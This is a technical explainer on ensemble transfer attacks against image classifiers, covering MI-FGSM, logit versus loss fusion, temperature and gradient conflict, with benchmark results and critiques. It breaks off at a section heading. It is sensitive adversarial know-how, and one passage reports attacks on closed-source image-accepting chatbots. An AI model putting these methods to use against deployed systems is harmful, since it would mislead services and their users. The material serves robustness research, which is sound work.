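# Ensemble surrogate attacks: combining and weighting several models to make adversarial examples transfer

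## Transfer attacks and the case for using several surrogate models

An ensemble surrogate attack tries to fool an image classifier that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker has full access to several other classifiers and searches for a small change to an image that makes all of them give a wrong label. A change that fools several different networks often also fools the hidden one. The method matters to anyone who runs an image-recognition service, and researchers use it to measure how robust a classifier is before anyone relies on it.

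### Classifiers, gradients and the pixel budget

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixels and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list. ImageNet, the photo collection used in most of this research, has 1,000 labels, such as "anemone fish" and "viaduct". The softmax function turns the raw scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one, and the label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

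A loss function measures how wrong that answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Engineers train a network by calculating how the loss changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to reduce it. An attacker runs nearly the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and finds how the loss changes with each pixel. The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, where $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label and $J$ the loss. It has one number per pixel value, positive where a brighter pixel would raise the loss and negative where a darker one would.

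Changing the pixel values along this gradient produces an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is an adversarial example. To keep the picture recognisable, the attacker changes no pixel by more than a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The most common budget is 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 16/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is about 6% of the full range, and a careful viewer can often notice it.

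### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the network they want to fool, so they can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker never sees the target model's weights or gradients. They instead compute gradients on a surrogate model they have full access to, and hope that the resulting image also fools the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the strict version of this setting, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while making the image. Other black-box attacks query the target and use its outputs.

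An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the one wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. In both cases, the "target model" is the network under attack. With 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack has 999 ways to succeed and a targeted attack has one. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that achieve the attacker's aim.

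### The attack loop

The simplest attack takes a single step: it moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction the gradient favours. The iterative sign attack, I-FGSM, splits the same budget over $T$ smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big), \qquad \alpha = \epsilon / T$$

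The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. With a budget of 16 and ten steps, each pixel moves by 1.6 per step and ends up at most 16 from its original value.

I-FGSM is very good at fooling the network it runs on and poor at fooling others. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, ran it on the network Inception v3 and fooled that network on every image, but the same images fooled its relative Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. The cruder one-step attack did better there, at 28.2%. Their remedy was to follow a running total of past gradients in place of the latest one. This is MI-FGSM, and it became the standard base for later work. It starts from $g_0 = 0$ and repeats three lines:

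1. Compute the gradient: $d_t = \nabla_x J(x_t, y)$. **This is the line that changes when several surrogates replace one.**
2. Add it to the running total: $g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + d_t / \lVert d_t \rVert_1$.
3. Take a step: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$.

Dividing by $\lVert d_t \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, keeps one step from outweighing the others just because its gradient is large. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. The method reduces to I-FGSM when $\mu$ is 0 and weighs all past gradients equally when $\mu$ is 1. Dong and colleagues found the best transfer near 1. For a targeted attack, the loss measures distance from the chosen label, and the third line subtracts the step instead of adding it. On Inception v4, momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%.

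With $K$ surrogates, the first line becomes $d_t = \nabla_x J_{\text{ens}}(x_t, y)$, where $J_{\text{ens}}$ is a single loss computed from the outputs of all $K$ networks. In the simplest case, it is the average of their losses. Lines 2 and 3 stay the same. Each step requires $K$ gradient computations.

In the same paper, Dong and colleagues took four normally trained networks, attacked three of them together with equal weights, and tested on the fourth. Inception v3 misclassified 87.9% of the images when it was held out, compared with 69.8% when they attacked only the best surrogate for it. Across the four held-out networks, the ensemble improved on the best single surrogate by 18 to 22 percentage points, with the same perturbation budget and the same ten steps.

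### The first leave-one-out experiments

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced the ensemble idea before MI-FGSM, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, and later papers copied their design. They used five ImageNet networks: ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They drew 100 images that all five networks labelled correctly and chose by hand a target label for each that was far in meaning from the true one, such as "sea lion" for a pug. They then attacked four networks with equal weights and tested the resulting images on the fifth, repeating this with each network held out in turn.

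Their untargeted attacks already transferred well from a single network, but their targeted attacks almost never did. For each hidden network, the table gives the best result from any single other network and the result from the other four together.

| Hidden network | Chosen label, best single surrogate | Chosen label, four surrogates | Any wrong label, best single surrogate | Any wrong label, four surrogates |
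|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% | 81% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% | 83% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% | 95% |

These attacks had no per-pixel cap. Liu and colleagues ran a standard optimiser for 100 steps and measured the average distortion afterwards. The ensemble did not get its results by changing the images more. For targeted attacks, the single-surrogate figures in the table come from a rerun at about the same distortion (roughly 31 on the 0 to 255 scale). For untargeted attacks, the ensemble images were less distorted, at about 17 against 23.

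The sample is small, with each percentage point representing one image, but a jump from 5% to 38% is far too big for chance. The results also varied with the hidden network. A hidden ResNet always had two other ResNets among the surrogates, and the three ResNets took the chosen label 38 to 46% of the time. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no close relative among the surrogates and took the chosen label much less often. So even in the founding experiment, the gain seems to have depended on which models the attacker held as well as on how many.

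Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service whose models and training data they knew nothing about. Clarifai returned a label close to the target label for 18% of the targeted ensemble images, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. This comparison is less controlled than the leave-one-out one because the ensemble images had more distortion here (about 31 against 24) and the researchers judged by eye which labels were close.

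These results come from tests on networks from 2014 and 2015. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used a plain ensemble attack to try to make four vision transformers output a chosen label. Vision transformers are a newer family of classifier that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. The attack produced the chosen label less than 1% of the time on each model.

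### A recent result that is weaker than it looks

The advantage of ensembles also seems to hold for medical images. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on four sets of medical images, including skin lesions and chest X-rays, using four convolutional networks and three transformers. On models that the study counts as unseen, the ensemble attack succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with 80.5 to 81.4% for the six single-surrogate attacks.

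There are two reasons to discount the gap. First, the ensemble attack combined gradients from all the surrogates in an architectural family, and Curl and colleagues then tested it on models from that same family. The "unseen" target was therefore apparently one of the surrogates, which would explain why the ensemble did almost as well on unseen models (92.3%) as on seen ones (93.4%). Second, the networks had ImageNet weights and no further training on medical images, yet the study counted every wrong label after the attack as a success. A network that has never learned the labels for skin lesions will get many of them wrong without any attack. This fits the study's finding that a sixteenfold increase in the budget raised transfer success on convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%.

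### The usual test

Wang and colleagues use the set-up that most papers on transfer now share, with 1,000 images, perturbations of up to 16/255, and ten steps of 1.6/255 each, or 300 steps for targeted attacks. They test on four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences.

Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training data so that the network learns to resist them. Randomised smoothing has the classifier label many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common answer. HGD, NRP and DiffPure clean the image before it reaches the classifier. HGD and NRP use networks trained to remove perturbations, while DiffPure adds noise and then uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind image generators, to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. HGD is unusual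 because ensemble attacks helped to build it. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the version that won a 2017 defence competition was trained on 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterative attacks on many models at once.

The images come from that competition. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes how the organisers collected pictures absent from public datasets, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave participants 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 for the final scoring. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for judging adversarial images with human viewers, rejects the set partly because some pictures carry watermarks or look edited. It also warns that an attack counts as successful whenever the target would have mislabelled the clean image anyway.

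That warning seems to apply to the benchmark. Liu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues used only images that their networks classified correctly, but Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success. Their adversarially trained target is wrong on 39.7% of images under I-FGSM and 40.6% under the much stronger MI-FGSM, so most of these errors seem to be mistakes it would make without an attack. The perturbation budget is another weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) treats untargeted transfer at 16/255 as the common protocol, but adds stricter tests because large distortions can inflate success.

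With those cautions, the benchmark gives a fairly clean comparison between one surrogate and several. MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone fools the nine models that neither attack touches (the transformers and the defences) 27.7% of the time on average. The equal-weight average over all four convolutional networks reaches 52.2%. The gain is very uneven:

| Target | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
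| Four transformers (mean) | 22.8% | 54.4% |
| HGD | 17.9% | 63.0% |
| NRP | 58.5% | 93.8% |
| Adversarial training | 40.6% | 43.4% |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4% | 31.4% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 20.6% |

Extra convolutional surrogates help a lot against transformers and trained denoisers, but very little against the other three defences. Transfer can also improve without extra models. MEF, an attack that samples gradients around the current image to find a flat region of the loss, reaches 69.7% on the same nine models using only ResNet-50 as the surrogate, though it computes more gradients per step than plain MI-FGSM.

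### Surrogates as training data

Dong and colleagues close their paper with an analogy that suggests why more surrogates should help, and most later methods rely on it. They compare making an adversarial example to training a model. The perturbation corresponds to the weights, since the optimiser adjusts it, and the surrogates correspond to the training examples. Success on the surrogates then corresponds to training accuracy, and transfer to a hidden target corresponds to generalisation, the ability of a trained model to handle data it wasn't trained on.

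In experiments, I-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 stayed high as it took more steps on that network, but its success rate on other networks slowly fell. This is much like a model that trains too long on too little data and does worse on new data. MI-FGSM's success rate on the other networks held steady.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, credit Dong and colleagues with the analogy and use it to sort the field. Better optimisers such as momentum correspond to better training algorithms. Resizing or shifting the image before each gradient computation corresponds to data augmentation, and adding surrogates corresponds to collecting more data. They also put the idea in a form that later proofs build on. What the attacker really wants is an image with a high loss on average over all the classifiers it might meet:

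$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\big[J(f(x'), y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of possible classifiers. The attacker cannot compute that average, so they average over the few networks they have, just as someone training a model uses a training set in place of all possible data.

The analogy with generalisation is loose. The standard theory assumes many examples drawn independently from one source, but an attacker typically has three or four surrogates picked by hand. These are often trained on the same photographs and are sometimes as closely related as ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Chen and colleagues note that the computation required usually keeps the number of surrogates small, and so they argue for algorithms that get more out of a few.

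## Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

An ensemble attack has to turn the outputs of several networks into one number to maximize or minimize. The attacker can average the networks' logits, probabilities or losses, a choice researchers call the fusion. Changing the fusion requires no extra models or gradient computations, so any improvement comes only from how the attack combines the outputs.

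### The three formulas

Write $l_k(x)$ for the logits of surrogate $k$, $p_k(x)$ for its probabilities and $p_{k,y}(x)$ for the probability it gives to label $y$. Each surrogate has a weight $w_k$. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The three ensemble losses are:

$$\text{Probabilities:}\qquad J_{\text{ens}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_{k,y}(x)$$

$$\text{Logits:}\qquad J_{\text{ens}} = -\log q_y(x), \qquad q(x) = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x)\Big)$$

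$$\text{Losses:}\qquad J_{\text{ens}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J_k(x,y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log p_{k,y}(x)$$

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, credit Liu and colleagues with averaging probabilities and Dong and colleagues with averaging logits and losses. They note that the experiments set every weight to $1/K$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, instead credit Liu and colleagues with averaging losses, so when a paper names its baseline after Liu and colleagues, it is worth checking which formula it uses.

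A network's logits are the logarithms of its probabilities plus a constant, so averaging logits gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. Loss fusion uses the same geometric mean without the rescaling, and probability fusion uses the arithmetic mean. For example, if there are only two labels and two networks give one of them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.455, the geometric mean is 0.095, and the rescaled geometric mean is 0.23.

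### What each fusion does to the gradient

The attack only uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, so that is where the three versions have to differ. For a single network, the chain rule gives:

$$\nabla_x J_k = \sum_{c} \big(p_{k,c} - \mathbb{1}[c=y]\big)\, \nabla_x l_{k,c}$$

The sum runs over the labels $c$, and $\mathbb{1}[c=y]$ is one when $c=y$ and zero otherwise. The term in brackets is the error signal, the probability the network gives a label minus the probability it should give. It is close to zero for every label when the network is almost certain of $y$, and close to minus one for $y$ when the network gives $y$ a probability near zero. The other factor, $\nabla_x l_{k,c}$, describes how each pixel affects the logit for label $c$.

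With loss fusion, the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each network contributes its own gradient with its own error signal:

$$\nabla_x J_{\text{ens}} = \sum_k w_k \nabla_x J_k$$

For probability fusion, let $P = \sum_j w_j p_{j,y}$ be the averaged probability. The gradient of $-\log P$ is $-\nabla_x P / P$. Since $J_k = -\log p_{k,y}$, the gradient of each probability is $\nabla_x p_{k,y} = -p_{k,y} \nabla_x J_k$. Substituting gives:

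$$\nabla_x J_{\text{ens}} = \sum_k s_k \nabla_x J_k, \qquad s_k = \frac{w_k\, p_{k,y}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_{j,y}}$$

Each network's gradient now has an extra factor, the network's share of the total probability on label $y$, which is close to zero if the network gives $y$ almost no probability.

With logit fusion, the loss depends on the networks only through the averaged logits, so there is a single error signal, which goes back through all of them:

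$$\nabla_x J_{\text{ens}} = \sum_k w_k \sum_{c} \big(q_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y]\big)\, \nabla_x l_{k,c}$$

Each network's influence now depends on the size of its logit gradients $\nabla_x l_{k,c}$, and no longer depends directly on how close that network is to giving the wrong label. A network with logits on a larger scale has larger logit gradients and therefore more influence.

The formulas also differ in memory use. With loss fusion, the attacker can process the networks one at a time and add up their gradients. Logit fusion needs every network's logits before backpropagation can start, so the attacker must either keep all the networks' intermediate results in memory or run each network forward twice.

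### A worked example with two networks

In an ensemble of two equally weighted networks, A and B, with only two possible labels, each network's gradient is its error signal times the gradient of its margin, the gap between its two logits. The size of the error signal is one minus the network's probability for the label in the loss.

Suppose that in an untargeted attack, model A gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.1. The attack has succeeded on B but not on A. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss computed on the attacker's chosen label. If A gives that label 0.9 and B gives it 0.01, the attack has succeeded on A but made little progress on B.

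| Fusion | Untargeted, signal for A and B | Targeted, signal for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.99 |
| Probabilities | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.099 and 0.011 |
| Logits | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.77 and 0.77 |

The table leaves out factors common to both networks. MI-FGSM rescales the combined gradient and then keeps only its signs, so only the ratio within a cell affects the result.

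The loss row is one minus each probability. For the probability row, the untargeted shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and multiplying them by the loss-row values of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.09 for both models. In the targeted case, A's share is 0.9/0.91, or 0.989, and B's is 0.011. For the logit row, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to margins of 2.2 and −2.2, which average to zero, so the shared signal is 0.5. In the targeted case, the margins of 2.2 and −4.6 average to −1.2, so the signal is 0.77.

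Loss fusion is a poor choice for the untargeted attack because it puts nine times as much weight on the network that already gives the wrong label. It is a good choice for the targeted attack, where it puts ten times as much weight on the network that the attack has not yet fooled. Probability fusion weights the two networks equally in the untargeted attack, but in the targeted attack it puts nine times as much weight on the network where the attack has already worked. Logit fusion weights both networks equally in both attacks.

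The reason is that cross-entropy cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. An untargeted attacker can keep raising the average loss by pushing B's probability for the true label from 0.1 to 0.001, which raises B's loss from 2.3 to 6.9, while A still labels the image correctly. With averaged probabilities, reducing B's probability to zero only brings the average down to 0.45, and any further drop has to come from A. In a targeted attack with loss fusion, once A's loss is near zero, nearly all the remaining improvement has to come from B. With averaged probabilities, A alone can raise the average for the target label to about a half.

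Probability fusion can eventually shift its weight to B, because once A's probability for the chosen label reaches 0.999, A's signal shrinks to about 0.001 and B's, at about 0.01, becomes the larger one. But by then the attack has used some of its steps on A, which matters when it has only ten. Real targeted attacks also start much lower than 0.01. The supplement to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, the paper that introduces BASES, a method for searching over model weights, reports that DenseNet-121 gives the benchmark's chosen labels an average probability of about nine in a million on clean images. If one surrogate starts at 10 in a million and another at 0.1 in a million, probability fusion gives the first a hundred times the weight, although neither is close to predicting the chosen label.

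At the start of an untargeted attack, every network is usually right and confident. If two networks give the true label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, loss fusion gives signals of 0.01 and 0.1, and probability fusion gives almost the same ratio. Both methods therefore put the least weight on the most confident network, which is likely to be the hardest to fool, while logit fusion does not.

For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues maximized $\log(1-p_y)$, which has a ceiling of zero, rather than cross-entropy. The size of the error signal then becomes $p_y$ instead of $1-p_y$, so averaging these losses would give signals of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, putting more weight on the network that is still right. Much of the trouble with loss fusion in untargeted attacks therefore comes from cross-entropy. When probabilities are averaged, changing the loss doesn't affect the ratio of the networks'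 contributions, because any loss computed from the averaged probability multiplies both by the same factor.

### Dong and colleagues' comparison

Dong and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of the three fusion methods. They repeated their leave-one-out experiment with each one and kept everything else the same. The table gives MI-FGSM's untargeted success rate on the hidden network, along with the best result from any single surrogate for comparison.

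| Hidden network | Best single surrogate | Losses | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.8% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 62.1% | 72.5% | 77.4% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.9% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6% | 65.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |

Fusing logits worked best against every hidden network. It also worked best with I-FGSM and the one-step attack, though its lead with the one-step attack was only about three points. With MI-FGSM, logit fusion beat probability fusion by 3.4 points and loss fusion by 6.2, averaged over the four networks.

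Those gains are useful but small compared with the gain from using several surrogates instead of one. Averaging losses, the worst of the three methods, beats the best single surrogate by about 13 points on average, and averaging logits beats it by about 19. So roughly two thirds of the ensemble's advantage in this experiment comes from the extra models, regardless of how the attacker combines them.

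The results on the surrogates fit the worked example. With I-FGSM, the success rate on the three attacked networks was between 93.8% and 98.2% for loss fusion and at least 99.5% for logit fusion. This would be expected if loss fusion keeps raising the loss of networks that already give the wrong label while others still give the right one. When ResNet-152 was the hidden network, averaging probabilities did slightly better than averaging logits on the other three (99.9% against 99.6% with I-FGSM), although Dong and colleagues describe logits as best on the surrogates without exception.

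Their own explanation is brief. Logits capture the logarithmic relationships between probabilities, they write, so averaging them brings together the fine detail of all the networks' outputs. The algebra allows a more specific version. Let $Z$ be the sum, over all labels, of the geometric mean of the networks' probabilities:

$$J_{\text{logits}} = J_{\text{losses}} + \log Z, \qquad Z = \sum_c \prod_k p_{k,c}^{\,w_k}$$

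$Z$ equals one when all the networks give the same probabilities and is smaller when they disagree. An untargeted attacker who raises the logit-fused loss therefore raises both the average loss and the agreement between the networks. Suppose the photo shows a red fox, and one network's second choice is "coyote" and the other's is "red wolf". Loss fusion pushes each network towards its own second choice, while logit fusion pushes both towards the same mixture of the two. An error that several networks share seems more likely to carry over to another one, but the comparison did not test this conjecture. In a targeted attack the extra term has the opposite effect, because a smaller $Z$ lowers the loss, but the attacker has already fixed the label the networks should agree on.

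### Later comparisons

Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the untargeted comparison with a more varied set of models. Their surrogates were ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet, and their targets were VGG-19, ResNeXt-50 and two transformers, ViT and Swin. They used MI-FGSM with ten steps and images from all 1,000 classes. Logit fusion succeeded 82.3% of the time, probability fusion 73.5% and loss fusion 72.4%. Attacking the surrogates one after another did better, at 85.2%.

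The order is the same as in 2017, but the gap between logits and losses is wider, at almost ten points. That is more than the paper's ensemble tricks gained. Removing the parts of the surrogates' gradients that oppose each other added between 1.3 and 1.9 points to each fusion method. Giving every surrogate a differently transformed copy of the image added 4.2 points with logits but only 0.7 with losses.

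Zhang and colleagues argue that logits do better because they give a stronger gradient, since probability fusion multiplies each gradient by an additional factor smaller than one. That explanation is doubtful, at least for the attack they ran, because a factor that shrinks every network's gradient equally has no effect once the attack takes the sign of the gradient. The relative weights of the networks' gradients still matter. Zhang and colleagues' formula for logit fusion is also only approximate, because it uses the average of the networks' probabilities as the shared signal instead of the softmax of the average logits. In the targeted example above, their formula would give 0.55 instead of 0.77.

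The evidence is different for targeted attacks. The supplement to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* compares the three fusions in targeted attacks on VGG-19 with 20 surrogates and a budget of 16. It notes the earlier claim that logits are best, but reports that a weighted combination of losses did as well as the other two or better. This agrees with the worked example, in which only loss fusion concentrates on the network that the attack has not yet fooled.

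This evidence is thin, though, because the test used only 100 images and one target, VGG-19, and the surrogates included its close relatives VGG-13 and VGG-16. BASES also queries the target and adjusts the weights after each answer, so only the start of each curve shows pure transfer. Its margin loss, known as C&W after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest logit among the other labels minus the chosen label's logit. If the comparison used this loss, loss fusion and logit fusion would give nearly the same result whenever the surrogates have the same highest-scoring other label, which may be why the supplement finds them close.

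In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the equal-weight baseline for targeted ensemble attacks produced the chosen label at least 98.9% of the time on three of its four surrogates, but only 40.4% of the time on the fourth, VGG-16. A loss computed from a joint output allows this, because three networks can bring the average to the chosen label while the fourth lags. Averaging the losses would have kept VGG-16's own loss in the sum and its gradient large. The benchmark did not vary the fusion method, so the joint loss is only one of several possible causes.

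### What recent papers use

Averaging logits with equal weights is now the usual choice for image classifiers, and authors almost always justify it by the 2017 comparison. Xiong and colleagues used logit fusion as their baseline because it was "confirmed better than the ensemble on predictions or losses". Yang and colleagues chose it for "its simplicity and effectiveness". *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which proposes a new way to find flat regions of the loss, averages the logits of pairs of networks with equal weights. The theoretical paper *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) still lists averaging probabilities, logits and losses as popular methods.

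The default is well supported for untargeted attacks, where the comparison by Zhang and colleagues confirms it on newer and more varied target models, but it is less secure for targeted attacks. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020) uses logit fusion for targeted attacks and cites the same 2017 result. Dong and colleagues state that their findings hold across attack settings, and they won the targeted track of the 2017 competition with an ensemble attack. However, the fusion comparison in their main text is untargeted, and the worked example gives reason to expect a different result when the attacker wants a particular label.

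Averaging logits also requires networks with the same list of labels, which many current targets lack. In experiments on object detectors, BASES keeps the loss on which each detector was trained and adds up the weighted losses, since detectors with different designs have no common logits to average. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) similarly attacks commercial chatbots that accept images. Its surrogates are image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers without any labels. For each encoder, it measures how far the altered image is from a chosen target image, and it minimises a weighted sum of those distances. As attacks move from classifiers to systems of this kind, loss fusion becomes common again because there is no alternative.

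### Logit scale and temperature

Multiplying all of a network's logits by three makes it more confident without changing the labels it predicts. Differences in logit scale between networks matter a great deal in an ensemble attack, but they arise for reasons that have little to do with the image features the networks use. Label smoothing, for instance, keeps the gaps between logits small by training a network towards slightly less than full confidence in the true label.

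Suppose networks A and B both have a margin of 2 in favour of the true label, and their margins are equally sensitive to the pixels. Both then contribute equally to the attack gradient under every fusion. Multiplying B's logits by three raises its margin to 6 and triples the gradient of that margin. The table shows how much each network contributes after this change, both at the start of the attack and later, when the attack has turned both margins negative by the same proportion.

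| Fusion | At the start (margins 2 and 6) | After success (margins −2 and −6) |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | A pulls 16 times harder | B pulls 3.4 times harder |
| Probabilities | A pulls 14 times harder | A pulls 14 times harder |
| Logits | B pulls 3 times harder | B pulls 3 times harder |

A change that affects none of B's labels has shifted the balance by a factor of 3 to 16, in a direction that depends on the fusion. Logit fusion is the least affected, and its bias is constant. This may partly explain why it does well with networks trained with different recipes, although none of the comparisons above measured logit scale.

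The standard way to change the scale is to divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. With one surrogate and a sign-based attack, temperature matters only by changing how much each rival label contributes to the gradient's direction, because the gradient's overall size cancels. With several surrogates, it also changes each network's influence. In logit fusion, dividing network $k$'s logits by $T_k$ has the same effect as dividing its weight by $T_k$, so an attacker who sets weights without checking logit scale doesn't know the effective weights. Dong and colleagues' winning untargeted entry in the 2017 competition averaged the logits of eight networks and gave one of them, an adversarially trained Inception v3, a quarter of the weight of the others. That network's influence would also have depended on the size of its logits.

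At a high temperature, loss fusion and logit fusion become nearly the same attack, because every network's probabilities are nearly uniform and so every network has nearly the same error signal. Yang and colleagues' formula for logit fusion accidentally describes loss fusion at a raised temperature, since it divides each network's logits by the number of networks, computes a loss for each and adds the losses. Their algorithm averages the logits in the ordinary way.

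Some targeted losses avoid the softmax. The Logit attack, which Wang and colleagues include in their benchmark, raises the logit of the chosen label. Because this loss is linear in the logits, averaging losses and averaging logits give identical gradients, and the gradient does not shrink as a network nears the chosen label. The Logit Margin attack keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits, either with a fixed temperature or with the gap between the two largest logits. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the Logit and Logit Margin attacks averaged 14.8% and 14.5% success over the benchmark's 13 models, so rescaling gave no advantage. With only one surrogate, this comparison doesn't test how rescaling affects the balance between surrogates.

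Attackers can also correct the imbalance directly in two ways. One is to give each network its own temperature, chosen so that the networks have similar logit gaps on clean images. This removes differences in scale but keeps differences in the attack's progress, so a targeted attack with loss fusion still concentrates on the network where it has made the least progress. The other is to rescale each network's gradient to the same length before adding the gradients together. MI-FGSM's own normalisation does not do this, because it acts on the combined gradient.

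Rescaling each gradient to equal length should help most in untargeted attacks with loss fusion, where the unequal signals favour networks that already give the wrong label, and in ensembles of networks that were trained very differently. It can hurt targeted attacks with loss fusion, where the signals in the worked example are 0.1 and 0.99, because it would remove a difference that was directing the attack to the right network. Rescaling also gives more influence to a network whose gradient is small because it carries little information. Neither correction changes much when the networks have similar logit scales and the attack has made similar progress on each.

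## How much the models' gradients disagree

Rescaling the surrogates' gradients to the same length gives each network equal weight in the average, but the gradients can still point in different directions. If one network's loss rises when a pixel gets brighter and another's rises when it gets darker, the two gradients partly cancel when averaged. Researchers call this gradient conflict, and several ensemble methods exist mainly to reduce it.

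### Measured similarity is close to zero

The usual measure is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between two models' gradients on the same image:

$$S(a,b) = \frac{\nabla_x J_a \cdot \nabla_x J_b}{\lVert \nabla_x J_a \rVert_2 \, \lVert \nabla_x J_b \rVert_2}$$

The cosine similarity between two models' gradients is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and the gradient has one entry for each. In that many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, with a cosine similarity typically within about 0.003 of zero.

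Real networks' gradients are only slightly more alike than that. Liu and colleagues (2016) measured the cosine between the gradients of each pair of their five ImageNet networks, averaged over the test images. The highest value was 0.04, between ResNet-152 and ResNet-101, which corresponds to an angle of more than 87 degrees. The other two ResNet pairs had 0.03, VGG-16 had 0.02 with every other network, and GoogLeNet had 0.01 with each ResNet.

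Xiong and colleagues took the sign of each gradient before computing a similarity matrix, because attacks like MI-FGSM ultimately use only the signs. They call the values "extremely low", but the matrix covers only one sampled image, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

Yang and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figures. Their Selective Ensemble Attack uses a different small set of surrogates at each step, and they measure the surrogates' diversity by the average cosine between gradients over all pairs. It was 0.0062 for three surrogates and 0.0055 for four, or 0.0061 and 0.0053 with signed gradients. If two signed gradients have cosine $s$, their signs, which determine whether to brighten or darken each pixel value, match on a share $(1+s)/2$ of the values. For two of these surrogates that is about 50.3%, where chance would give 50%.

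They also compared the averaged gradients at successive steps. The cosine similarity was 0.0023, even for an attack that kept the same three surrogates throughout, so gradients from successive steps are about as dissimilar as gradients from different networks. MI-FGSM's running total has always been a sum of nearly unrelated gradients, yet it transfers better than I-FGSM, which is a first reason to doubt that low similarity seriously harms transfer.

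Another way to measure conflict is to count the images on which two gradients have a negative cosine. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023) did this for ten networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, in *Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples*. VGG-16 conflicted with three networks they class as non-convolutional (ConvMixer, MLP-Mixer and the Swin transformer) on 45%, 52% and 50% of the images. It usually conflicted less often with other convolutional networks. They take these results as proof that gradient conflict is a problem, but two unrelated gradients would conflict on half of all images by chance. The results show that the networks' gradients are largely unrelated, not that they point in opposite directions.

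Researchers interpret such figures in opposite ways. Xiong and colleagues treat the differences between gradients as noise that leads the attack into poor local optima, while Yang and colleagues (2025) treat low similarity as desirable diversity. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) also favors low similarity and uses it to choose surrogate object detectors.

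### How short the average becomes

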